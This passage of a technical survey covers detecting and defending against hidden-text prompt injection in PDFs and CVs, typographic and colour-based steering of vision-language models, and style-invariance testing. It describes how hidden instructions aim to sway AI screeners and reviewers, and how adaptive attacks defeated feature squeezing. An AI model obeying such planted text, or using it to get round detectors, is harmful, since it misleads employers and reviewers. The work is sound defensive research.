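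Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors that look for injected instructions in extracted text, but they did not test PhantomLint. Their sample had 10,000 CVs, 100 of them with hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 CVs in total.

The 1% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate from manual checks that about 14% of their detector's alarms were false. They also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that their detectors had passed, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%. They describe 1% as a lower bound, but these checks do not establish that.

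To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly. In two, the OCR had failed on non-English letters, and the third had a passage deliberately set in very small type. The false-alarm rate of 0.09% is for the whole procedure, including the phrase filter. Most research papers contain nothing that resembles a prompt, so the OCR comparison probably ran on few blocks.

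Documents with visible prompts are a harder test because they pass the phrase filter and depend on the OCR comparison. PhantomLint raised no false alarms on them, but Murray had only six, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

The ICML test also doesn't show how many hidden prompts PhantomLint missed. The organisers had reported finding some in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have overlooked them.

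To catch unfamiliar wording, the tool could drop the phrase list and check every block, but this would expose it to many more OCR errors. In tests by Lee, Ak and colleagues, Tesseract misread 0.40% of words on clean pages, which would mean about 32 false discrepancies in an 8,000-word paper. The tool could report only runs of, say, five or more mismatched words. But OCR errors often occur together in formulas, foreign names and small print, so some false alarms would remain.

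Speed is another limitation. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. It averaged 44 seconds on the 119 real documents in the other test, many of them CVs of one or two pages. Times this similar suggest a large fixed overhead, such as loading the language model. On a different computer, Liu and Ming needed just over 20 seconds to render a whole academic paper and run OCR on it. Restricting OCR to suspicious blocks may therefore save less time than expected.

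Finding hidden text doesn't prove bad intent. The ICML 2025 organisers called it misconduct to hide a prompt that asks for a favourable review, but accepted hidden prompts meant to reveal whether reviewers were using AI, according to a statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2025). The following year's organisers hid such prompts themselves, according to Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026). A cross-check should leave out invisible words whatever their purpose, but an employer should find out how they got there before accusing an applicant.

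### Looking for evidence inside the PDF

A detector can also look for signs of hidden text in the PDF's drawing instructions, without rendering the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (July 2026) built the *CrackedPDFs* benchmark for this. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, forms and invoices, and made copies with and without hidden instructions. Of the benchmark's 29,322 files, 9,774 contain hidden instructions.

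The harmless copies are important because copying and editing a PDF can leave traces. If only the manipulated files had these traces, a detector could score well without learning anything about hidden text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also kept all versions of each document together in either the training data or the test data.

Their main detector combines extracted text with measurements from the drawing instructions, such as the position, size and colour of text. On 2,919 test files, it had an F1 score of 0.960. It found 971 of the 973 manipulated files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. But a third of the test files were manipulated. If only 1% were, as Zhang and colleagues estimate for CVs, only about one alarm in five would be real at the same error rates.

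Neither the drawing instructions nor the extracted text worked well alone in the other detectors that the paper treats as fair comparisons. Two models that used only the drawing instructions scored 0.502 and 0.651. Flagging every file would score 0.50 on this test set, so the weaker model had learned almost nothing useful. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the manipulated files.

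Another text-only model scored perfectly, but it relied partly on markers and stock phrases that the generator had left in the files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the known markers from the main detector's input. The main detector may still depend heavily on wording, since the drawing instructions alone were uninformative. The researchers grouped the files by original document rather than by hidden message, so similar messages could appear in both training and testing. Like PhantomLint, the detector might do worse on a hidden list of skills.

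The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods absent from its training data. For messages spelled out as acrostics, it scored the manipulated file higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian make no claim about real-world PDFs or scans.

Fixed rules avoid the dependence on wording. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for file structures that can make the stored text differ from the visible page. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per paper, but it flagged the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The 30 alarms they checked by hand all came from harmless fonts, mostly in papers written with the typesetting system TeX. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to compare with the rendered page, not to reject files outright.

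Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of checking CVs. In the first, software measures the size, contrast and visible ink of each piece of stored text, and a language model judges only the suspicious pieces. This took 1.35 seconds per CV, and 86% of its alarms were real. In the second, a VLM looks for differences between the page images and the extracted text. This took 24.82 seconds per CV, and 93% of its alarms were real. In some of its errors, the VLM reported plainly visible text as hidden. People reviewed 100 CVs that both methods had flagged and found that every alarm was correct, so agreement between the methods is strong evidence that an alarm is real.

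### Whose reading counts as visible

OCR can read near-white text that a person can't see. Models can also fail to read text that people can, as the September 2026 study by İncidelen and colleagues shows. Ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried to read the study's 300 images of outlined text laid over shaded text. The table gives the share of texts read without any error.

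| Text | Image size | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined | 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded | 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined | 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded | 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

People read both texts in 96% of the larger images. Telling the models that there were two texts, and how to separate them, did not help. Some models then returned a second text more often, but it usually had nothing to do with the real one.

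Suppose a PDF showed such an image and also stored both texts as characters. A check that used one of these models to read the page would report the shaded text as hidden, although people can read it. İncidelen and colleagues did not test Tesseract, so it's unclear whether PhantomLint would make the same mistake.

The human participants had unlimited time, and their instructions mentioned that an image might contain more than one text. The 96% therefore measures what people can read when they look closely, and a busy recruiter might notice much less. The study also used only one style of lettering.

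*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) points out that different programs can display the same Office document differently, so a single rendering shows only one program's version. Its tool, Prism, uses the file's display rules to work out which text is hidden, and uses rendering only for questions the rules leave open, such as reading order.

The right standard of visibility depends on the purpose of the check. If an employer wants to know whether an applicant tried to mislead a recruiter, the check should compare the stored text with what a person would see at normal size. Developers could calibrate PhantomLint's blur for this by showing people samples of faint text to find the contrast at which they can no longer read it, then adjusting the blur until OCR fails at about the same contrast.

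If the aim is to find which words could have influenced a model, the model's own reading of the page matters more. A scan usually has no stored text, so a comparison with stored text cannot help with a near-white sentence in one. For a software agent that receives page elements along with a screenshot, the words in those elements matter too.

Another reason not to delete all invisible text is that some of it describes charts and photographs for blind people who use screen readers. A pipeline can keep these descriptions, but it should label them separately so that neither the model nor a reviewer treats them as text visible on the page.

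## Comparing answers across altered copies of the image

A scan usually has no stored text to compare with the page, but software can alter any image and ask the model the same question about the altered copy. The pipeline accepts the answer if it stays the same; otherwise, it can adopt the new answer or send the page to a person. An altered copy is useful only if it lacks whatever misled the model in the original, so the choice of alterations matters more than their number.

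### Feature squeezing

The method comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are images with small, deliberate pixel changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplified each image and compared the classifier's output before and after. A photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog" when it has fewer colours, but the simplification often destroys an attacker's changes.

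Xu and colleagues reduced the number of colour levels and smoothed the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. A classifier gives every possible label a probability, and their score measures how far these probabilities move:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \sum_i \big|g_i(x) - g_i(s_k(x))\big|$$

Here g_i is the probability of label i, and s_k(x) is the k-th simplified copy of image x. The score ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 for complete disagreement. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary images triggered an alarm.

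On new images, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and 86% of those on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The false-alarm rate was 4.0% for the digits but 8.3% for the photographs, so developers should check a threshold on a second sample before relying on it. On the photographs, the detector caught only 43% of successful attacks made with one of the oldest methods, possibly because that method makes larger pixel changes than newer ones.

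Recolouring a word is also a large change, so these simplifications work poorly against it. For example, reducing each colour channel to one bit rounds every value to 0 or 255, so the strong green from Ide and colleagues, (0, 136, 0), would become a brighter green, (0, 255, 0).

These tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues designed attacks with the defence in mind and defeated it on every image they attacked. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on digits against a stricter threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. Choosing the black-and-white cut-off at random reduced this to 17%, but an attack prepared for three possible cut-offs raised it to about 47%.

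They also found that the attack almost never succeeded if no pixel could change by more than 30% of the full scale. That limit makes sense for attacks that must escape notice, but somebody who colours a word can exceed it, because readers take the colour for ordinary formatting. The strong green, for example, changes one channel by 53% of the scale.

### How QuISE edits the words

QuISE, the August 2026 method by Lu and colleagues, compares altered copies to defend VLMs against typographic attacks. It changes only the words that could affect the answer. Suppose a photograph shows an apple with a label reading "pear", and the question is which fruit it shows. QuISE would proceed as follows:

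1. The model answers the question from the original image. The label misleads it, and it answers "pear".
2. The model lists the words in the image, and an OCR program finds their positions.
3. The model selects the words that may influence its answer to this question, here "pear".
4. An editing program removes those words. The model then checks a shortlist of abstract words against the question and the cleaned image, and QuISE keeps two that are irrelevant to both, such as "theory" and "balance".
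5. Another program makes two edited images, each with one of the new words in place of "pear".
6. The model answers the question from both edited images.

The decision rule is

$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \in V \\ y_0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

where y₀ is the answer from the original image, y₁ and y₂ are the answers from the edited ones and V is the set of valid answers. A valid answer is one of the expected kind, not an empty reply or a refusal. If both edited images produce "apple", that answer replaces "pear". The two new words have to differ, because a model that simply repeated the label would otherwise give the same wrong answer twice.

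Lu and colleagues chose irrelevant words after comparing four kinds of replacement on 1,810 images. When replacements were relevant to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with those that were false for the image than with those that were true. With irrelevant replacements, accuracy was similar whether or not the image contained the thing named.

### Recovery, harm and clean text

Two rates measure the benefit and the damage. For each image, let c, a and d be 1 if the model is right on the clean image, on the attacked image and after the defence, and 0 if it is wrong. The *recovery rate* is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defence corrects, and the *harm rate* is the share of correct answers on attacked images that it spoils:

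$$\text{RR} = \frac{|\{c=1,\,a=0,\,d=1\}|}{|\{c=1,\,a=0\}|}, \qquad \text{HR} = \frac{|\{a=1,\,d=0\}|}{|\{a=1\}|}$$

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 clean images and an attack makes 40 of those answers wrong. If the defence corrects 30 of the 40, the recovery rate is 75%. If it also introduces an error into one of the 50 answers that the attack left correct, the harm rate is 2%.

The table gives the results on 8,558 attacked images.

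| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

A defence that uses less compute, which asks the model to inspect suspicious text before answering, corrected only 19 to 29% of the errors and made 2 to 13% of the correct answers wrong. QuISE's gain depends heavily on the attack. More than half of the images come from one benchmark with especially effective planted text, on which QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7%. On synthetic images from another benchmark, QuISE raised the model's accuracy from 89.2% to 99.2%.

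The harm rate covers only attacked images, but most pages in a document pipeline are clean, and every question about them requires reading text. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested 1,000 questions about text in clean images. For these, QuISE usually falls back to the original answer. If the question asks for a shop's name and the sign says "Harbour Books", the edited signs might say "theory" and "balance". The model then gives two different names, and the rule keeps "Harbour Books".

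This protection is incomplete, as Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its usual score on these questions with QuISE. The next table compares QuISE with other rules on the same model.

| Rule for accepting an edited answer | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean reading score kept |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.8% | 100% |
| One edited image, always accepted | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Two edited images, both agree (QuISE) | 78.0% | 80.5% |
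| Three edited images, at least two agree | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| Three edited images, all agree | 77.4% | 83.2% |

Requiring a second image to agree lowers accuracy under attack by 1.4 points but doubles the share of its reading score that the model keeps. Lu and colleagues also tried deleting the selected words instead of replacing them. On three open models, deletion came within 2.5 points of QuISE's accuracy under attack, but the share of their reading scores that the models kept was 37 to 42 points lower. Qwen2.5-VL kept about 40%, the same as with a single replacement, so the agreement rule probably accounts for most of QuISE's advantage over deletion.

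The remaining losses may come partly from questions with a likely default answer. If a sign says "Closed" and the question is whether the shop is open, the model may answer "yes" for both edited images, and the rule will adopt the wrong answer. Sentiment labels could fail in the same way, because nearly every loaded word in a review may influence its label. QuISE could replace all of those words, get "neutral" twice and overwrite a correct "positive".

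QuISE also needs at least six model calls whenever it edits an image: one for the original answer, one to list the words, one to select them, at least one to check the replacements and two for the edited images. Checking the candidate words one at a time takes more calls. The OCR and editing programs add computing time. If the model finds no influential text, QuISE stops after two or three calls. On clean photographs, it spoiled none of 9,006 answers to questions that did not require reading.

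Other defences avoid repeated calls by making the model less able to read. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) switched off 5 to 10% of the attention heads in CLIP models, choosing those that carry text into the vector for the whole image. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with planted labels rose by 17 to 22 points, but word recognition fell by about 8 to 30 points. *Dyslexify* advises against using these models where text recognition is useful, which rules them out for documents.

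### What restyling does to planted words

Before designing QuISE, Lu and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on 600 attacked images and two models. They altered only the planted words, changing their appearance in five ways and their meaning in five ways. The appearance changes were blurring the words, lowering their contrast, changing their font, rotating them slightly and shrinking them to half size. The meaning changes included replacing the word with a more abstract one, turning it into meaningless characters and deleting it.

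| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 88.9% |
| Attacked image | 57.1% |
| Planted words with changed appearance | 64.6% |
| Planted words with changed meaning | 86.6% |

The attack lowered the models' scores by 31.8 points. Changing the appearance of the planted words restored 7.6 of those points, about a quarter, and changing their meaning restored 29.5. Some of the 7.6-point gain may be because blurred or shrunken words were harder to read, which would weaken their meaning too. Restyling is therefore likely to give a pipeline little protection against planted words that stay readable.

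The result applies to typographic attacks and may differ for styling-based steering. A new font does not remove the meaning of the word "pear", which is what misleads the model. If a green "excellent" misleads the model through its colour, a black copy removes the colour and keeps the text, whereas replacing the word would destroy part of the review. The pilot did not test this directly because none of its five appearance changes was a recolouring.

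### Three copies for styled text

To check whether styling affects the answers, a pipeline could ask the model the same question about the original page and two normalised copies, using a separate call with identical settings for each. One copy is greyscale, which keeps differences in lightness, and the other is reprinted, which removes them.

This method depends on OCR, as a cross-check does, but the model always answers from an image. It therefore avoids false alarms caused by differences in how the model handles text and images.

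The table works through the running example with a green "excellent", using invented probabilities.

| Copy | Appearance of "excellent" | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | green | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | positive |
| Greyscale | dark grey among black words | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | positive |
| Reprinted | black, like the other words | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.06 | neutral |

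A majority vote returns "positive", the steered answer, because the word still looks different from its neighbours in two of the three copies. If all three labels must match, the page goes to a person instead.

If the model outputs probabilities, the feature-squeezing score can also detect shifts too small to change the label. The probabilities change by a total of 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.16 between the original and the greyscale copy, and by 0.24 + 0.23 + 0.01 = 0.48 between the original and the reprinted copy. The score is the larger total, 0.48, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of, say, 0.3.

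The pattern of answers also helps the reviewer narrow down the cause. If both altered copies had produced "neutral", hue would be the likely cause. Here only the reprinted copy did, so the cause could be lightness, font, layout or an OCR error. The reviewer should first check that the reprinted words match the page.

QuISE's rule would adopt a new answer whenever the two altered copies agreed, which is risky when a document's styling carries meaning. Suppose an account shows a loss in red without a minus sign. If the model answers "loss" from the original and "profit" from both altered copies, the rule replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The pipeline should correct answers automatically only for documents whose colour is known to be decorative.

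The sentiment experiment by Ide and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many steered labels the comparison could catch. Qwen2-VL's most extreme biases were +0.42 and −0.48. Since a label can move by at most two steps, at least 21 and 24 of its 100 labels, respectively, differed from those for the black versions. The same calculation gives a minimum of only two differing labels for LLaVA-Mistral. A reprint that matched the black version exactly would reveal all of these differences.

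False alarms would still be common. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models scored 2 to 8 points lower on clean renderings than on real pages, so some answers would change even without steering. If 5% of ordinary pages exceed the threshold, false alarms would far outnumber real ones wherever steering is rare, as they do in a cross-check.

The pipeline can make fewer model calls by running the model on the original and reprinted copies first, and on a greyscale copy only if the first two answers differ. If they differ on one page in ten, the average is 2.1 calls per question.

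### Bias that every copy shares

Voting works best when copies fail independently. If each of three copies has a 20% chance of producing the same wrong label, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

or about 10%. But if one cause affects all three copies together, they are all wrong 20% of the time, and the vote is unanimous.

Adding copies can strengthen a wrong answer. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) describes majority voting over images with slight rotations and small changes in brightness and contrast. This may average out random reading errors, but a green word stays green in every copy. If the colour misleads the model, nine such copies could outvote a single copy reprinted in another colour.

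Some errors don't depend on styling, so even well-chosen restyled copies share them. On Ide and colleagues' long sentences, for example, Qwen2-VL followed the second half regardless of colour, so comparing its answers across the 37 versions would have shown perfect agreement.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, prove this limit for charts and propose changing the data as well as the styling. Suppose a bar stands for 40 and the model always reads values 10 too high. It answers 50 whatever the colours and fonts, so restyled copies agree. If a program doubles the data and redraws the chart, the bar stands for 80 and the model answers 90. A consistent reader would have doubled its first answer to 100, so the mismatch reveals an error without anyone knowing the correct value. In symbols, the mismatch is

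$$\rho_g = d\big(\hat{y}_g,\; \varphi_g(\hat{y})\big)$$

where ŷ is the answer from the original chart, ŷ_g the answer after edit g, φ_g the change that the edit should cause in the answer and d the difference between two answers. For restyling, φ_g leaves the answer as it is, so an error that is the same in every style always gives a mismatch of zero.

Each edit misses some errors. If the model reads values 25% too high, it answers 50 for a bar worth 40 and 100 when the bar is doubled, so its answers look consistent. Adding 20 to the data exposes the error, because the model reads the new value of 60 as 75, not the 70 expected from its first answer. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that combining scaling with addition detects every error that multiplies the true value by a constant, adds a constant or does both, provided that the same error affects every copy and the comparison is exact.

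Of 200 wrong answers classified by hand, 151 had this form and the other 49 mixed up labels. Swapping two labels on a chart cannot reveal a model that always confuses those two. On 150 charts with six categories, moving every label along by one place raised an alarm for 44.0% of the charts, compared with 5.3% for a swap.

These edits require the data behind the chart, so they suit a report generated from a spreadsheet but not a scan. For written text, a program can edit the words that OCR extracted and then reprint them. Swapping the two halves of a long review should usually leave its overall label unchanged. Qwen2-VL tends to follow the second half, so the swap would change the label. None of the colour changes revealed this tendency.

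## Style-invariance tests in evaluation suites

A style-invariance test suite compares a pipeline's answers across altered copies of a fixed set of pages, usually before deployment and again after each model update. Making similar comparisons for every incoming page adds model calls for as long as the pipeline runs. The suite cannot catch a steered answer on a new page, but it shows how often styling changes the pipeline's answers and which kinds of styling do so.

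### Rules instead of correct answers

A style-invariance test is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which checks a metamorphic relation and so needs no list of correct answers. For styling, the relation is

$$f\big(r(x,s),\,q\big) = f\big(r(x,s_0),\,q\big)$$

where r(x, s) is a page with the words x in style s, s₀ is the plain style, q is the question and f is the pipeline's answer.

Researchers have already tested VLMs in this way. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes VRPTEST, which varied the colour, shape, font and position of marks that direct a model to part of an image. These changes caused large differences in accuracy.

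A pipeline that calls every review "neutral" would pass every style-invariance test. The suite therefore also needs pairs for which the answer must change, such as a clause with and without a strikethrough, or a review before and after "wonderful" replaces "terrible". In font tests by Zhou and colleagues, models asked about type style answered "regular" for 67 to 80% of the samples, whatever the true style. Their answers were stable because they mostly failed to detect the difference.

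### Choosing pages and styles

The test pages should come from the pipeline's own work and use its usual questions. They should include close decisions, because easy pages limit how many answers can flip between styles. If a model is right on 95% of pages in both styles, and each question has one right answer, its answers can differ on at most 10% of pages. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, notes the same link between accuracy and flip rate.

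Next, two people mark every page where styling carries meaning, such as a loss shown in red or a struck-out clause. These pages move to the set where the answer must change when the styling does. If they disagree about a page, it is better to leave it out.

The table gives an example of five factors, each with a plain value and three variants.

| Factor | Plain value | Variants | Side effect to control |
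|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the positive words | black | green, red, blue | lightness changes along with hue |
| Weight of the positive words | regular | bold, italic, bold italic | words become wider or narrower |
| Contrast of the other words | 21 to 1 | 10, 7 and 4.5 to 1 | some models may misread them |
| Font | Arial | Times New Roman, Courier New, Brush Script | line breaks move |
| Type size | 12 points | 9, 16 and 24 points | fewer or more words fit on a line |

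Changing one factor at a time takes 15 variants of each page. Changing two at a time takes another 90, and all combinations come to 4⁵, or 1,024. A standard design from combinatorial testing covers every pair of values with only 16 images, but most of those images change four factors at once, so testers have to follow up each flip to find which factors caused it.

A smaller selection of variants can also work, depending on which ones are chosen. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. The flip rate over a few orders correlated well with the rate over all of them, but the result depended on which orders were selected.

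A style variant can change more than the property it is meant to test. To keep layout constant, Ide and colleagues fixed the line breaks and word positions once for each sentence and reused them in every colour. Testers can't keep word positions identical across fonts, but they can at least keep the same words on each line. Ide and colleagues did not match their colours for lightness, so comparing their red and green also compares a darker word with a lighter one. By the luminance formula, a green of (0, 76, 0) would match their strongest red, (136, 0, 0).

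Each variant also needs a check that the model under test can read it. Ide and colleagues had each model read single words, and gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for anything else. A page is harder to read than a word, so a suite for documents should ask for a transcript of the whole page. The check has to be repeated for each model. In additional tests of eight models, Liu and colleagues found that 9-point type and brush lettering made most of them perform worse, and that several did much worse on images than on text even when the type was clean.

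Testers should keep variants that the model misreads and report two flip rates, one for all pages and one for pages the model transcribed correctly. A flip caused by misreading still harms the user, but it needs a different fix from one that occurs when the model reads the page correctly.

### Fixed settings and repeated runs

The prompts, model version, image size and temperature should match those of the real pipeline and stay the same throughout the test. The suite then queries the model about each plain page at least twice to measure the noise floor, which is the difference between identical runs.

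Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this noise. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical once the software processed each request the same way, regardless of what else was in the batch. Replies with different wording can still give the same label, so testers have to measure the noise in the answers they use.

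Token probabilities vary most between runs when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several types of hardware and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where a balanced review falls.

Noise can also depend on the time of day. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that measurements made only on quiet evenings may miss variation that appears under heavy load. If testers run all the plain pages on Monday and all the green ones on Tuesday, they may mistake an effect of server load for an effect of colour. Mixing plain, repeated and styled requests in random order avoids this.

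*One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that reordering a question's options changed closed models' answers about as often as asking the identical question again. Reordering clearly caused extra changes only for gpt-6-luna. Without the repeated runs, option order would have seemed to affect all of these models.

### How many flips are too many

Suppose the suite compares 1,000 reviews in plain black with the same reviews after the positive words turn green, and 30 labels differ. The observed flip rate is 3%, but another sample of reviews would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

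$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.03, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.3%.

Even if a test finds no flips, the true flip rate may be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, when n pairs produce no flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

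These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 reviews in ten styles each, they are not, because a close decision may flip in several styles. With m pairs per review and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 270 independent pairs, and the interval widens to 1.5–5.8%. Adding reviews is usually better than adding styles.

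Testers should also record the direction of each flip. If 24 of the 30 labels move up and six move down, green probably pushes labels upwards, even though the net shift is only +0.018 on the sentiment scale. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests.

#### Subtracting the noise floor

In another invented example, each of 1,000 reviews has two plain runs and one green run. The table compares the second plain run and the green run with the first plain run.

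| | Same label in the repeat | Different label in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in green | 935 | 15 |
| Different label in green | 35 | 15 |

The green version changes 50 labels and the repeat changes 30, so colour accounts for about two percentage points. The 15 reviews that change in both columns reveal nothing about colour. McNemar's test compares the 35 that changed only in green with the 15 that changed only in the repeat:

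$$\chi^2 = \frac{(35-15)^2}{35+15} = 8$$

If colour had no effect, a value this high would occur about once in 200 tests. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 3.4 points.

Subtraction can miss an effect on close decisions. Suppose a model labels a plain review "positive" in half its runs and "neutral" in the other half. Two plain runs then disagree 50% of the time. If green raises the share of "positive" labels to 90%, a plain run and a green run still disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The subtraction gives zero even though the share of "positive" labels has risen by 40 percentage points. For close decisions, testers should run each version several times and compare how often each label appears.

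#### Scores that mislead

Some suites report the share of pages on which the model gives the same answer in every style. This score can fall as the number of versions grows, as with the ten images per question in REST+. If each style changes the answer on 3% of pages, independently of the other styles, the score would be 91% for three styles and 33% for 36. If every style changes the answer on the same pages, the score stays at 97%. Scores from two suites are comparable only if the suites use the same styles.

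Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because those changes can cancel out. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave Anthropic's document service the same medical exam questions in two file formats. Accuracy was 55.4% in one and 57.2% in the other, yet 16.1% of the answers differed. If every difference involved one right answer, the service got about 7% of the questions right only in the first format and about 9% only in the second. These nearly cancel out in the average, but that doesn't help a user who depends on one particular answer. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a study of software agents that fill in forms, likewise found that variation in the overall score understated how many cases changed between repeats.

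### A worked suite with file formats

The suite by Zhang and colleagues shows how these parts fit together, but it varies file format rather than styling. It presents each item as plain text, Markdown, JSON (named fields) and CSV (a table in text form). It has 250 items from each of four datasets: medical exam questions, patient records for deciding who needs care first, decisions about people that test for discrimination, and credit-card records for predicting default.

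Zhang and colleagues uploaded the files to services from OpenAI (GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). They ran each file three times per service at temperature 0, for a total of 48,000 runs (4 services × 4 datasets × 250 items × 4 formats × 3 runs). Each reply had to contain a decision and up to ten pieces of evidence from the file.

The suite checks three relations:

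- **Decision.** All four formats should lead to the same decision.
- **Evidence.** The evidence should be similar in all formats. A program assigns each piece to a category such as age or symptom, then divides the number of categories that two replies share by the number that appear in either. A result below 0.3 is a violation. For example, {age, gender, symptom} and {symptom, history} share one of four categories, which gives 0.25.
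- **Stability.** If three runs agree in one format, they should also agree in the others.

The table gives the average violation rates over the four services.

| Dataset | Decision | Evidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 50.4% | 16.4% | 51.9% |
| Care priority | 38.2% | 20.0% | 54.8% |
| Decisions about people | 15.0% | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Credit-card default | 61.8% | 28.6% | 57.5% |
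| Average | 41.3% | 25.1% | 45.3% |

In one case about prioritising care for two patients, GPT-4o read a plain-text file, noted a leg fracture and concluded that both patients should have equal priority. When it read the CSV version, it cited the patients' jobs and gave one of them high priority.

The evidence relation can reveal problems that the decision alone does not show. In 36% of evidence violations, or about 9% of all cases, the evidence changed but the decision did not. A similar check would suit styling tests, because a coloured word might change which facts a model cites before it changes the answer.

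Zhang and colleagues did not subtract ordinary run-to-run noise from the violation rates. Suppose a service gives one decision 80% of the time and another 20%, whatever the format. Single runs in four formats would disagree in 59% of cases, and comparing three runs in each format would violate the stability relation in 87%. The 45% stability figure is therefore weak evidence that format affects decisions.

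The evidence against CSV is much stronger. On the medical questions, OpenAI's service changed 1.9% of its answers between plain text and Markdown but 65.7% between plain text and CSV, and its accuracy fell by 52 points with CSV. Noise that affected all formats equally could not produce such a difference. However, the worst format varied between services, and Google's lost only 1.2 points on the same CSV files.

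Another result suggests that a whole round of runs went wrong. On the care-priority records in CSV, OpenAI's service averaged 69.9% accuracy over three rounds but gave the same decision in all three for only 14% of records. If the rounds were independent repeats, all three should have been right for at least 34% of records (0.699³). Two rounds with about 98% accuracy and one with about 14% would produce both the 69.9% average and the 14% agreement. A temporary fault in the service could have caused this, so test reports should give each round's results separately.

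Two experts checked 20 sets of converted files and found the content equivalent in all of them. With no errors in 20 sets, up to about 14% of all sets could still contain a conversion error, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters more for small differences between formats than for CSV's largest losses.

### Automated search for failures

A fixed list of styles reveals only the failures testers thought to look for. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a tool that generates variants automatically by changing both the image and the question. It does not yet vary text styling, but its procedure would suit styling tests.

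The tool starts with an image and question that the model answers correctly. It then creates altered images and reworded questions, discards those likely to change the correct answer, and tests each of the rest alone before combining them. In one example, a model called some doughnuts "brown" when only the shading was changed slightly, and when only the question was changed, from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?". It answered "yellow" when both changes were made together.

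Each combined failure comes with four results: the original, each change alone, and both together. Testers need the two single-change results to tell whether the combination caused the failure. The tool first combines changes that the model has handled correctly on their own, which led to about 17% more combined failures being found on average with the same number of calls.

Two changes can cause a flip simply by adding up. Let η be the model's margin, meaning how strongly it prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If the effects of the two changes add, the predicted margin with both is

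$$\tilde{\eta}_{\text{both}} = \eta_{1} + \eta_{2} - \eta_{\text{original}}$$

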